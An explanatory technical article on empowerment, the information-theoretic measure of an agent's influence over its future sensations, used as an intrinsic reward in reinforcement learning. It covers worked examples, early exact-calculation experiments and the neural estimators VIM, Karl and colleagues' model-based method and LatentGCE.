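# Deep variational empowerment agents in physics simulators and on real robots

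## What empowerment measures and how it serves as a reward

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a general guide to behaviour for any animal or robot without a particular task, and summarised it as "keep your options open." Since 2015 researchers have trained neural networks to estimate empowerment, usually with a variational lower bound, a computable quantity that never exceeds the true value. They then use the estimate as a reward, training simulated bodies and a few physical robots to seek situations where it is high. The agents get no reward for balancing, standing up or escaping a pursuer, but researchers hope these behaviours will emerge anyway, because an agent lying on its back, for example, can influence very little.

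### Agents and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At every moment the agent is in some state, such as a cell on a grid or a set of joint angles and speeds. It chooses an action, such as a step to the left or a motor torque, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes the policy to increase the sum of rewards over time.

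Usually an engineer writes the reward, and writing a good one takes work. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of walking, which has no obvious formula. Engineers instead reward a consequence of walking, such as moving fast, and keep adjusting the formula after seeing what the agent does. An intrinsic reward avoids this because the agent computes it from its own interactions with the environment, without reference to a task. Many intrinsic rewards encourage exploration by rewarding surprise or learning progress, whereas empowerment rewards control. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to the subject, points out that an agent with great influence over its world has no reason, by this measure, to explore further, even if it knows little about that world.

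### From mutual information to empowerment

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair draw from four cards has 2 bits. The mutual information between two random quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces the entropy of the other:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Engineers use mutual information to describe communication channels. A sender transmits X, noise may corrupt it, and the receiver gets Y. How much Y reveals about X depends on both the noise and how often the sender uses each signal. A sender who always transmits the same signal conveys nothing, even over a noiseless channel. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution over the sender's signals can achieve, so it depends only on the channel.

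Klyubin and colleagues treated the environment as a channel of this kind. The agent's actions are the signals, and its later sensor reading is what arrives. The empowerment of a state s is the capacity of the channel when the agent starts from s:

E(s) = max over ω of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state or sensor reading, and ω, the source distribution, assigns a probability to each action.

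In a state with four actions and no randomness, if each action leads to a different state, the best source distribution gives each action a probability of 1/4, and empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the actions lead to the same state, only three outcomes remain. Equal probabilities on the actions would then give the outcomes probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and a mutual information of 1.5 bits. The maximum comes from making the outcomes equally likely, with a probability of 1/3 on each action that has its own outcome and 1/6 on each of the two that share one. Empowerment is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If all four actions led to the same state, empowerment would be zero. Salge and colleagues show that in any discrete world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

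The difference between 1.5 and 1.58 bits is small, but the gap can be much larger. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) describe a state with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and the last to another. If all the actions are equally likely, the mutual information is about 0.05 nats. (A nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits.) The maximum is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which is the right value for a choice between two outcomes.

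Randomness makes the outcomes of different actions overlap, and actions whose outcomes overlap each count as less than a full option. Continuous worlds need some randomness because without it, Jung and colleagues note, practically every action leads to a slightly different place, and every state gets the same maximal score. They therefore add a little noise to their simulations to represent the limited precision of sensors and motors. Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive, so the choice of what it senses partly determines which states score well.

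A can be a sequence of n actions, where n is the horizon and S′ is the state after the last action. On an unbounded grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 (2.32 bits) at a horizon of one step and log₂ 13 (3.70 bits) at two. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe the horizon as the foresight of the measure, meaning that an object the agent cannot reach within n steps does not change the value.

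Longer horizons also make the maximisation more important. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states, one of which is a trap the agent cannot leave. From one of the other states, the agent has two actions with distinct outcomes, so it has two options. At a horizon of five steps it has 32 action sequences, and a large share of them end in the trap. Weighting all 32 equally gives an effective count of 1.14 options, while the maximising distribution still gives 2.

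### Scoring a state and moving towards it

The definition contains one maximisation, and training an agent adds another. The inner optimisation holds a state fixed and looks for the source distribution ω that brings out the most influence from there. Its product is a score for the state. The outer optimisation takes these scores as rewards and trains a policy π to reach states where they are high:

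maximise over π the expected value of Σ γᵗ E(sₜ)

where γ, a number below one, gives later states less weight.

The source distribution ω and the policy π can differ greatly when an action leads to a dead end. Suppose that one of the four actions in the earlier example leads to a trap, while all four outcomes remain distinct. The source distribution still assigns that action a probability of one quarter, because falling into the trap is distinguishable from the other outcomes. The trap itself has zero empowerment, so a policy trained on the empowerment scores will avoid it. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly use the source distribution only for the agent's internal planning and use a separate policy to act. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic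 Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state".

In training, Karl and colleagues run the policy π for a number of steps through a model of the environment. At each state, they branch off from this trajectory, take a single step with an action drawn from ω, and use the result to estimate the state's empowerment. The main trajectory then continues under π. Mohamed and Rezende use a simpler outer step, in which the agent takes the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment one step ahead. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) uses a single action distribution both to steer the agent, through its mean, and to probe how much influence the resulting path offers, through its spread.

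The phrase "empowerment maximisation" is a little loose. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that empowerment is determined by the state, the dynamics and the available actions, so a policy cannot raise the empowerment of a given state and can only move the agent to states with higher empowerment.

States with high empowerment may not be the ones people want the agent to be in. Death or a fall reduces empowerment to zero or close to it, so researchers expect agents that maximise it to survive and keep their balance. But Salge and colleagues concede that the agent will not seek a desired goal state if that state has low empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who examine empowerment as a candidate measure of power for AI safety, prove a stronger result. They show that a machine that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer a control panel with vast influence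 over things the person does not care about to one that would let the person reach every goal they might have.

### Potential and effective empowerment

The empowerment described so far is potential empowerment, the most influence an agent could exert from a state. Effective empowerment is the influence it exerts under a particular set of behaviours, measured by the same mutual information but without maximising it. In the example with a duplicated outcome, an agent that tries its four actions equally often has an effective empowerment of 1.5 bits, compared with a potential empowerment of 1.58 bits.

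*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment. A hiker who climbs to the summit and stays there is in control, since every trail down is open, while one who sets off down a chosen trail is exerting control. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the summit, and a set of behaviours with high effective empowerment includes many different routes down.

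The distinction matters for interpreting the experiments because many methods learn only skills, which are policies selected by a code and trained so that an observer could recover the code from what the policy does. The agent usually starts from one fixed state, and nothing in the training moves it to a state with higher empowerment. Skills can still help with the inner optimisation. Effective empowerment never exceeds potential empowerment, so the effective empowerment of any skills learned from a state is a lower bound on that state's potential empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) relies on this bound, using skills to estimate the empowerment of states and a second policy to seek out states where the estimate is high.

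### Fixed plans and reactive ones

Open-loop empowerment measures what an agent can do with action sequences fixed in advance, while closed-loop empowerment measures what it can do with policies that react to observations. In a world without randomness the two are equal, because the agent can predict every observation beforehand. With randomness, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, closed-loop empowerment is at least as high as open-loop empowerment, because a fixed sequence is a policy that ignores its observations.

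Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, found otherwise in a grid with an open square where a wrong step sends the agent to a trap. Which steps are wrong depends on the cell, and moves sometimes fail, so an agent that follows a fixed sequence loses track of its cell and ends up in the trap. Open-loop empowerment is therefore lowest in the open square and highest in a narrow corridor beside it, and an agent guided by it would stay in the corridor. An agent that observes its position can cross the square safely. Gregor and colleagues compare following a fixed sequence to driving through a city using a list of steering movements written beforehand.

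The gap also appears without traps. Gregor and colleagues trained two agents in a grid of four rooms, 25 cells on a side, with a random push after each step. One agent saw its position throughout each run, and the other saw only the start and end. Over 25 steps, the first could reliably reach about 46 different states and the second about 5. Both numbers are learned estimates, so some of the difference may come from training, but the difference grew with the size of the grid, as expected if noise accumulates. Mohamed and Rezende's estimator is open-loop and the 2026 skill-based method is closed-loop, so their scores for the same state measure slightly different things.

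### Why researchers turned to learned estimates

The standard exact method for the inner optimisation is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972. It starts with equal probability on every action. For each action it computes a number d that measures how far that action's outcomes differ from the average outcome over all actions. It then multiplies the action's probability by eᵈ, rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, and repeats until the value settles. In the example with the duplicated outcome, d is ln 4 for the two actions that have an outcome to themselves and ln 2 for the duplicates. Multiplying 1/4 by 4 and by 2 and rescaling gives the correct answer, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, after one pass, though noisy worlds generally take more.

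Computing empowerment this way requires enumerating too many action sequences and states. Five actions over ten steps make almost 9.8 million sequences, and in the version that Jung and colleagues use, the computation per pass grows with the square of that number. The number of states can grow even faster. Mohamed and Rezende give the complexity as Nᴷ S² for N actions, K steps and S states, and a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, more than 10¹²⁰. This computation scores only one state, but the outer optimisation needs a score for every state the agent may visit.

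Continuous worlds add a further difficulty because the sum over future states becomes an integral. Jung and colleagues approximated it by random sampling but kept a discrete list of actions. If actions are also continuous, the average outcome is itself an integral over all possible actions, which Karl and colleagues identify as the intractable step. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, knew of no generally applicable algorithm for the continuous case. The fastest approximation they listed treats the channel from actions to sensors as linear with Gaussian noise. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes Blahut–Arimoto as too slow to run on an operating robot. The algorithm also requires the probability of every transition, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have.

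A neural network trained on the agent's experience avoids the enumeration and can estimate a state's empowerment almost instantly. Errors in the estimate need not affect the outer optimisation because, as Mohamed and Rezende observe, the choice of action depends on where empowerment is highest. If the estimate were too low by the same amount in every state, the agent would behave as it would with exact values. But a lower bound can be further below the true value in some states than in others, which can lead the agent to the wrong state.

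According to Ji, Lin and colleagues, theory and small experiments had led people to expect that empowered agents would gather resources, alter their surroundings to their advantage, and stay alive. In October 2026 they wrote that no earlier method was both stable and able to scale to the large environments where such behaviour would be hard to achieve. The experiments therefore test whether agents that follow learned estimates of empowerment behave as agents with exact values did. Where they do not, the estimate may be inaccurate, the policy that follows it may be poorly trained, or people may have been wrong to expect that high empowerment would look like sensible behaviour.

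## What exact calculation produced in small worlds

Agents guided by exact or nearly exact empowerment have balanced a pole, crossed lava on a bridge they built, and kept away from an unpredictable neighbour. But several well-known early results are only maps of empowerment that no agent acted on, and others depend heavily on what the experimenter let the agent sense.

### Open positions and useful objects

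In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues placed a single box in an unbounded grid. The agent could step in four directions or stay put, and it sensed its own position and the box's. Nothing in this world was random, so they could compute empowerment over a five-step horizon by counting outcomes. Far from the box, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. An immovable box blocks some paths, so empowerment near it falls to as little as 5.86 bits, a loss of three cells. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment nearby to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 outcomes, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places and so count as different outcomes.

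This attraction depends on the sensor. When Klyubin and colleagues kept the pushable box but removed its position from the sensor reading, every cell scored 5.93 bits again, so an agent with that sensor would have no reason to approach the box.

They also mapped a maze of 10 by 10 cells. In five steps, the agent can reach 11 cells from the worst-placed cell and 46 from the best-placed. At ten steps, the cells with high empowerment tended to be those with a short average path to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covers only what is within ten steps. A much longer horizon would not help, because once the agent can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, every cell has the same score and the map cannot guide the agent.

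In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues let an agent act, unlike in the previous two worlds. They used a standard control engineering problem in which a cart carries a hinged pole. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons for 0.06 seconds at a time. To score a state, they simulated all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes from 625 slightly different starting points, sorted the pole's final angle into 101 bins, and computed the channel capacity with Blahut's algorithm. The agent then chose the push that led to the state with the higher score.

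This kept the pole upright, although the score doesn't measure balance. A pole that leans too far will fall whatever the agent does, so its empowerment is zero, while a pole near the vertical can still end up at many different angles. States in which the pole leans to one side and swings back quickly scored up to 0.07 bits more than the upright position, but the agent couldn't reach them with any sequence of pushes. It therefore balanced the pole partly because its motor was limited.

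### Survival and altered surroundings

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani gave the agent a world of earth blocks that it could rebuild, loosely modelled on Minecraft. The agent's twelve actions were moving in one of four directions, taking or placing a block in any of the six adjacent positions, destroying the block it was carrying, and doing nothing. It could carry one block at a time.

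Twelve actions over a horizon of 15 steps make about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences, so the researchers sampled 1,000 sequences at random. They ran these through an exact model of the world and took the logarithm of the number of different positions where the agent ended up. This estimate can be too low but never too high, because it misses positions that few sequences reach. It therefore favours places from which the agent can get to many positions by several routes. Each turn, the agent took the action that led to the highest estimate.

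The researchers first tried three kinds of body in a world 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, with the lowest five levels filled with earth. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent removed the blocks in its way. An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because it could never have got out of a hole. Positions it could dig down to still inflated its score, even though it could not have returned from them. The researchers also estimated how much empowerment each body would have had in the worlds the others left. The climber and the flyer each left a world that suited its own body better than the other's.

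They then added lava, which kills an agent in any adjacent position and so reduces its empowerment to zero, without any explicit penalty for dying. In a world divided by a stream of lava, the agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. It only compared the scores of states one action ahead, so it did not plan to build a bridge. Picking up the block already raised the score, because the agent could then place it and cross within the 15-step horizon.

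In a harder version the lava gradually spread over the surface, and in about 50 trials the agent never touched it. Most often it placed a block and stood on it as an island, sometimes doing nothing afterwards. In other trials it dug a hole, sealed the top and excavated tunnels, or it stopped the flow with a dam or a trench. Its behavior varied because of the random sampling. The researchers accept that an agent trained with a large penalty for touching lava would also avoid it, but that agent would have no reason to extend its tunnels once it was safe.

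The block world offers little evidence about gathering resources. The agent could carry only one block, and its score depended only on the agent's own final position. A stockpile would have raised the score only if it let the agent reach more places within 15 steps.

### Other agents

A second agent makes the outcome of an action uncertain. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) simulated two disc-shaped agents on a flat plane. Each accelerated constantly and could choose only how far to turn, up to 45 degrees either way. One followed empowerment over four steps and sensed its own position and velocity at the end.

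For these continuous quantities they used the linear Gaussian approximation. They allowed five turning angles, which gives 625 sequences of four turns, and simulated each sequence ten times. From the 6,250 results they computed how each turn varied together with each sensor reading, and how much variation the turns left unexplained. They treated the unexplained part as noise. After a change of coordinates that makes the noise equal in every direction, the relation separates into independent channels, with a total capacity of

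C = max Σ ½ log(1 + gᵢPᵢ)

where gᵢ is the strength of channel i relative to the noise and Pᵢ is the power assigned to it. The maximum is over ways of dividing a fixed total power between the channels. Without that limit the capacity would be infinite.

When the other agent moved at random, empowerment dropped sharply in places where a collision was possible but not certain. When it moved in a straight line that the first agent could predict, the drop was much smaller. An agent that always chose the turn with the best next score avoided the random mover on all but three of the plotted trajectories, but collided with the predictable one on most of them. The agent was therefore avoiding unpredictability rather than contact. Collisions did no damage in this simulation, and the rebound could even increase the range of places an agent could reach. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent whose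 motors broke in a collision would avoid every collision.

Evidence that empowered agents coordinate is weaker. *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007) studied two agents on an 8-by-8 grid with edges that wrap around. Each agent could move one cell in any of four directions, and the horizon was a single step. The researchers varied how much each agent sensed of the other's position and how large the agents' bodies were, which affected how often they collided. They also added noise to the sensors. Information about the other agent raised empowerment only if the two could collide, but the values were below 0.02 bits and neither agent acted on them.

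The same researchers then placed 1,000 agents on a 100 by 100 grid and let each one move towards the sensor readings with the highest empowerment. The agents formed dense clusters, some with a ring of other agents around them, but none of these structures lasted. Each agent sensed only the number of agents in the 7 by 7 square around it. An agent in empty space would read the same number wherever it stepped, so it could influence its sensor only near other agents. With a sensor that reported position, the agents would have had much less reason to gather.

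In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv calculated how much two agents could gain by coordinating. They placed the agents on a line, where each could move left, move right or stay. If the agents start side by side, their nine pairs of actions lead to only six outcomes, because four of the pairs leave both agents where they were. Agents that coordinate can make the six outcomes equally likely and achieve log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, between them. Agents that choose independently achieve at most 2.5 bits. If the agents start with two empty cells between them, they cannot collide in one step, so coordination gains nothing.

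Capdepuy and colleagues expected agents driven by such measures to coordinate spontaneously, but they did not test this with agents that acted. They also calculated capacity for the pair, and an agent that maximises its own empowerment does not necessarily maximise the pair's. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise notes that the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

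### A learned estimate checked against exact values

In 2015 Mohamed and Rezende tested whether a neural network could reproduce exact empowerment values. They used rooms with at most 400 positions, five actions (four moves and staying put) and a horizon of five steps. They calculated the exact value for every position with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and estimated it from images of 20 by 20 pixels with their own method, variational information maximisation (VIM).

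The learned and exact empowerment maps matched closely in three room layouts. Empowerment was highest at the centre of a large room, at the crossing of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors between two connected rooms. For the connected rooms, the learned and exact values had a reported correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90. Squaring the correlation would give about 1, so this R² presumably measures how close the learned values were to being equal to the exact ones. If so, the learned values were off by a consistent amount or proportion, which would leave the order of the positions almost unchanged, and therefore the agent's behaviour too.

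All of these rooms were static. Movable objects multiply the number of states, and Mohamed and Rezende had no exact values for the scenarios that contained them:

- In a room with a box, empowerment was low around a fixed box and high around a movable one, in agreement with earlier exact maps. A row of four movable boxes also attracted high values.
- In two rooms separated by a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door.
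- In a maze and in a corridor, the agent built a wall that stopped flowing lava from reaching it.
- In a three-dimensional physics simulation, the agent was a rolling sphere with another sphere in pursuit. If the predator caught it, the simulation moved it to a random location. Empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape.

The predator scenario differs most from the grids because its positions and forces are continuous. The only evidence for it is a few plotted paths, with no survival rate or comparison with another kind of agent. The results with moving objects therefore show that learned estimates can produce plausible behaviour, but not that the estimates were accurate.

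### Why small worlds were easy, and what to look for in larger ones

In most of these experiments the agent had the rules of its world, so it could try an action in simulation, return to the starting state and try another, which a physical robot cannot do. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged that most of their 2008 experiments needed a "detachable" model of this kind. The exception was a specially arranged test with an AIBO robot dog. Mohamed and Rezende's agent learned from experience without a model, but in worlds small enough for it to see most situations many times.

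The agents also had few actions and short horizons. The pole-balancing agent chose between two pushes and looked 0.6 seconds ahead. Researchers still use exact calculation for small problems. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) applies it over a fixed horizon, and *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) applies it to a grid with five actions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates probabilities from sampled play in small text games, then uses Blahut–Arimoto to find the maximum empowerment.

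Finally, the experimenters chose sensors that suited the behaviour they were studying. The block-world agent sensed only its location, so its score rewarded mobility, and the agents that clustered could sense only each other. A walking robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds, and it can influence many of them in ways unrelated to standing up or going anywhere. All of that influence counts toward its score unless someone limits what the robot senses.

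The small worlds suggest six behaviours to look for in larger ones:

- Moving to open positions: the agent goes to places or postures from which it can reach many others, and it stays near them.
- Avoiding traps and death: it survives longer than an agent acting at random, with no reward for survival.
- Gathering resources: it collects things that are useful only later. The small worlds contain little more than a single carried block and a key.
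- Using objects: it approaches things it can move and does something with them, beyond bumping into them by accident.
- Reshaping the environment: it leaves behind changes that give it more options, as the climbing agent did with its staircases and as Ji and colleagues reported in 2026 for agents in the survival game Crafter.
- Coordinating with others: agents adjust their actions to one another in a way that increases their influence. Apart from the temporary clusters, this was a prediction from calculated capacities.

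## How neural networks estimate empowerment from data

Calculating empowerment exactly requires the probability of every outcome of every action sequence, but a learning agent has only a record of its actions and what happened next. Mohamed and Rezende train a network to infer the action from its outcome, as do Karl and colleagues. If the network can tell the actions apart, they had different effects, so the agent had influence. A third estimator, LatentGCE, learns a simplified description of the dynamics and uses a formula to compute empowerment from it.

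### The variational lower bound

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that an outcome reveals as much about the action as the action reveals about the outcome. It can therefore be written in terms of uncertainty about the action:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

As an average over actions a drawn from the source distribution ω and the outcomes s′ that follow, this becomes

I(A; S′ | s) = E[ln p(a | s′, s) − ln ω(a | s)]

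The term p(a | s′, s) is the posterior, the probability that the agent took action a, given that it started in s and ended in s′. The source ω is easy to evaluate because the researcher chooses its form. The posterior is not, because by Bayes' rule

p(a | s′, s) = p(s′ | a, s) ω(a | s) / p(s′ | s)

and the denominator averages over all possible actions. This is the same integral that makes the exact calculation intractable when actions are continuous.

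In 2003 David Barber and Felix Agakov proposed replacing the posterior with a distribution q(a | s′, s) that is easy to evaluate. In the empowerment estimators, q is a neural network, the decoder. The substitution gives

Î = E[ln q(a | s′, s) − ln ω(a | s)]

Subtracting Î from the true mutual information cancels the terms in ω and leaves

I − Î = E[ln p(a | s′, s) − ln q(a | s′, s)]

For each outcome s′, averaging this difference over actions gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical. Î therefore never exceeds I, and training the decoder to raise Î moves q towards the true posterior.

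The state with four actions, two of which share an outcome, shows how much an inaccurate decoder can lower the estimate. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, the true mutual information is 1.5 bits. An exact decoder gives the right action a probability of 1 after either unshared outcome and gives each of the two possible actions a probability of 1/2 after the shared outcome, so its estimate is also 1.5 bits. A half-trained decoder that handles the shared outcome correctly but gives the right action a probability of only 1/2 after the other two outcomes yields an estimate of 1 bit. An untrained decoder that gives every action a probability of 1/4 after any outcome yields an estimate of zero, although the agent's influence is unchanged.

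A poor decoder thus makes the empowerment estimate too low. So does a poor source distribution, since empowerment is the maximum over all sources. A state can get a low score only because the networks have had little training data from it.

In exchange, the estimator no longer needs the transition probabilities, which determine which outcomes occur but don't appear inside either logarithm. Mohamed and Rezende point out that it is enough to sample actions, observe the outcomes and take the average. The average over a small sample can still exceed the true value by chance, because the guarantee applies only to the expected value.

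### VIM: learning from experience without a model

VIM takes as input short pieces of the agent's recent experience, each containing a start state, K actions and an end state. If the states are images, a convolutional network first compresses each one into a vector. The output is one number for each state, its estimated empowerment. Training alternates between updating the decoder and updating the source.

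Ordinary supervised learning trains the decoder to give high probability to the actions that the agent took. The decoder predicts these actions one at a time. It predicts the first from the start and end states, and each later one from those states and the preceding action. With five possible actions and a horizon of five steps, it needs five sets of five probabilities instead of a separate probability for each of the 3,125 possible sequences.

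For a fixed decoder, the best source distribution has an exact form:

ω*(a | s) = exp(β u(s, a)) / Z(s), where u(s, a) = E[ln q(a | s′, s)]

The quantity u is high for action sequences that the decoder can usually recover from their outcomes. The normalising constant Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all sequences. Substituting ω* back into the objective gives the empowerment estimate, (1/β) ln Z(s). In the four-action example, with β = 1 and a decoder that is exact when all four actions are equally likely, the numerators are 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so Z is 3. The source probabilities are then 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the estimate is ln 3, in agreement with Blahut–Arimoto.

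Adding up Z directly would bring back the enumeration of every sequence. Mohamed and Rezende avoid this with a regression. They train a distribution over sequences, h(a | s), together with a single number for each state, ψ(s), to minimise the squared error

(β ln q(a | s′, s) − ln h(a | s) − ψ(s))²

The probabilities in h must add up to one, so h cannot account for the normalising constant Z(s), and ψ(s) has to approximate ln Z(s). After training, a state's empowerment can be computed with one pass through the network for ψ and dividing the output by β.

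Mohamed and Rezende include the parameter β because the maximisation over ω can fail. If the source is a Gaussian distribution, for instance, its variance can grow without limit. They therefore cap the entropy of the source. A β above 1 enforces the cap by giving the entropy less than full weight, which also lowers the estimate. In the four-action example, β = 2 reduces it from 1.10 nats to 0.46. The regression adds errors in either direction, so VIM's estimate for a state can exceed the true value, even though the method starts from a lower bound.

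The computation required by Mohamed and Rezende's main method grows only linearly with the horizon and the number of actions, unlike that of Blahut–Arimoto. It also grows with the square of the size of the hidden layers. They also developed versions that used a model of the environment. One of these drew a set of action sequences, simulated several outcomes of each, and adjusted the sequences' weights with an approximate Blahut–Arimoto update. Its computation grew with the square of the number of sequences, and accurate estimates usually required many sequences. Because accurate models were also hard to learn, they built their main method without one.

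VIM's main weakness is that each network trains against the current version of the other. When the decoder improves, the best source changes, and the new source produces outcomes that the decoder has trained on less.

### Karl and colleagues: training through a model of the dynamics

Recorded experience contains the outcome of the action the agent took, but not how that outcome would have changed if the action had been slightly different. Karl and colleagues argue that this is why VIM needs its entropy cap. Without that information, adjusting the source to raise the bound amounts to making the source more random. Their method uses a differentiable model of the environment to calculate how a small change in the action would affect the next state.

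The source and the decoder are both Gaussian distributions whose means and variances come from neural networks. To draw an action, the method takes a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and computes

a = μ(s) + σ(s) ε

All the randomness is in ε, so the action varies smoothly with μ and σ. The predicted next state varies smoothly with the action, and the decoder's score varies smoothly with both. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each weight in a network affects the result, can then run from the decoder's score through the model to the source. A wider spread of actions raises the entropy of the source, but it lowers the decoder's score once the outcomes become hard to tell apart. These two effects balance, so the spread needs no separate cap.

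For a simulated pendulum, Karl and colleagues used the known equations of motion. In their other environments, they learned the dynamics with a Deep Variational Bayes Filter, a network trained on recorded sensor readings and control signals. The network compresses the readings into a latent state, an internal description made up of 32 numbers for a ball in a box and 64 for a two-legged walker. It learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action.

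While the agent is running, the filter makes two estimates of the latent state, one from the previous state and action and the other from the current sensor readings. It averages them, giving more weight to the one with the lower variance. This keeps the estimate from drifting away from the real state. The filter has a variational bound on the probability of the recorded readings, which is separate from the bound on empowerment.

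With a model in place, their Algorithm 1 trains the source, the decoder and the policy π together:

1. Run π through the model for T steps, from each of M starting states.
2. At every state along the way, draw one action from ω, predict one next state, and compute ln q − ln ω. This single sample is a noisy estimate of the state's empowerment.
3. Add up the estimates along each imagined trajectory to score π. Subtract a penalty for moving far from a standard normal distribution, which helps to keep π from getting stuck on a poor solution.
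4. Use backpropagation to adjust ω and q so that the estimates rise, and π so that its score rises. Then repeat.

Training produces a policy, and the agent does not calculate empowerment while it acts, so choosing an action takes a short, fixed time. Most of the policy, source and decoder networks had a single hidden layer of 128 units. During training, each update needs M × T one-step predictions in addition to the imagined trajectories.

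The score in step 3 sums one-step empowerment values, which differs from computing empowerment over T steps. On a grid, a cell three steps from a wall has the same one-step empowerment as the centre of the room, but its five-step empowerment is lower. The sum is useful because T can change without retraining the source or the decoder. Karl and colleagues also built a version with a true multi-step horizon, using a decoder that predicts one action at a time, as in VIM. For a single ball and a pendulum, the two versions gave similar results.

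The bound holds for the dynamics in the model, so if the model wrongly predicts that different actions lead to different places, the estimate can exceed the agent's real empowerment. The Gaussian decoder can keep the estimate too low, however long training continues. For example, if a hard push to the left and a hard push to the right both lead to the same state, the true posterior has two separate peaks, which a single Gaussian can't represent. Karl and colleagues note that more flexible distributions could tighten the bound.

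### LatentGCE: a formula in place of a bound

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, objected that estimators based on variational bounds are often biased, unstable in training, and in need of a great deal of data. Their alternative, Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment or LatentGCE, has no decoder that infers actions from outcomes and no learned source distribution. It builds on the linear Gaussian channel that Salge and colleagues had used, for which the best source follows from a formula. The earlier work assumed that the channel was known, while LatentGCE learns it from data:

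f(s′) = G(s) · φ(a) + η

Here s′ is the state after H steps, a is the sequence of H actions, and η is Gaussian noise. The networks f and φ turn states and action sequences into latent vectors, and a third network produces the matrix G for each start state. The aim is to find latent descriptions in which the nonlinear motion of a walking body's joints approximately follows a linear equation. G can differ from one state to the next, so the relation has to be linear only within the horizon.

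Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and cut its trajectories into start states, action sequences and end states.
2. Train the networks so that G(s) · φ(a) predicts the latent end state. A second part of the loss requires that the original states and actions can be reconstructed from their latent vectors. Without it, the networks could predict perfectly by turning everything into zeros.
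3. Calculate the capacity of the channel G(s) for each state visited.
4. Use the capacities as rewards for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Step 3 first uses a singular value decomposition to separate G into independent directions. In each direction, one combination of actions moves the latent state along one line without affecting the others. The capacity is the largest sum of ½ log(1 + gᵢPᵢ) over these directions for any division of a fixed power P into shares Pᵢ, the same formula that Salge and colleagues applied to their disc-shaped agents. Zhao and colleagues use the singular values of G as the strengths gᵢ, whereas the textbook formula for noise with a variance of 1 uses their squares.

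Water-filling gives the best division of the power. Each direction has a floor at height 1/gᵢ, so strong directions have low floors. Power is poured in like water until it is used up, and each direction's share is the depth of water above its floor. With strengths of 4 and 1 and a total power of 1, the floors are at 0.25 and 1 and the water rises to 1.125. The shares are 0.875 and 0.125, and the capacity is 1.17 bits, compared with 1.08 for an equal split. If the total power is below 0.75, the water doesn't reach the second floor, and the weaker direction adds nothing to the capacity.

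The limit P affects which states score well. A low limit favours states where the agent has one strong form of influence, while a high limit raises the relative scores of states with many weaker ones. P limits the latent actions, which may be scaled quite differently from the torques a real motor can produce.

LatentGCE trains two sets of parameters, one for the channel and one for the policy, while Zhao and colleagues count three for the variational methods. Each estimate takes one pass through the networks, a singular value decomposition, and a short search for the water level. Zhao and colleagues didn't find the decomposition to be a bottleneck, and they used the method with a horizon of 64 steps on a simulated hopping robot.

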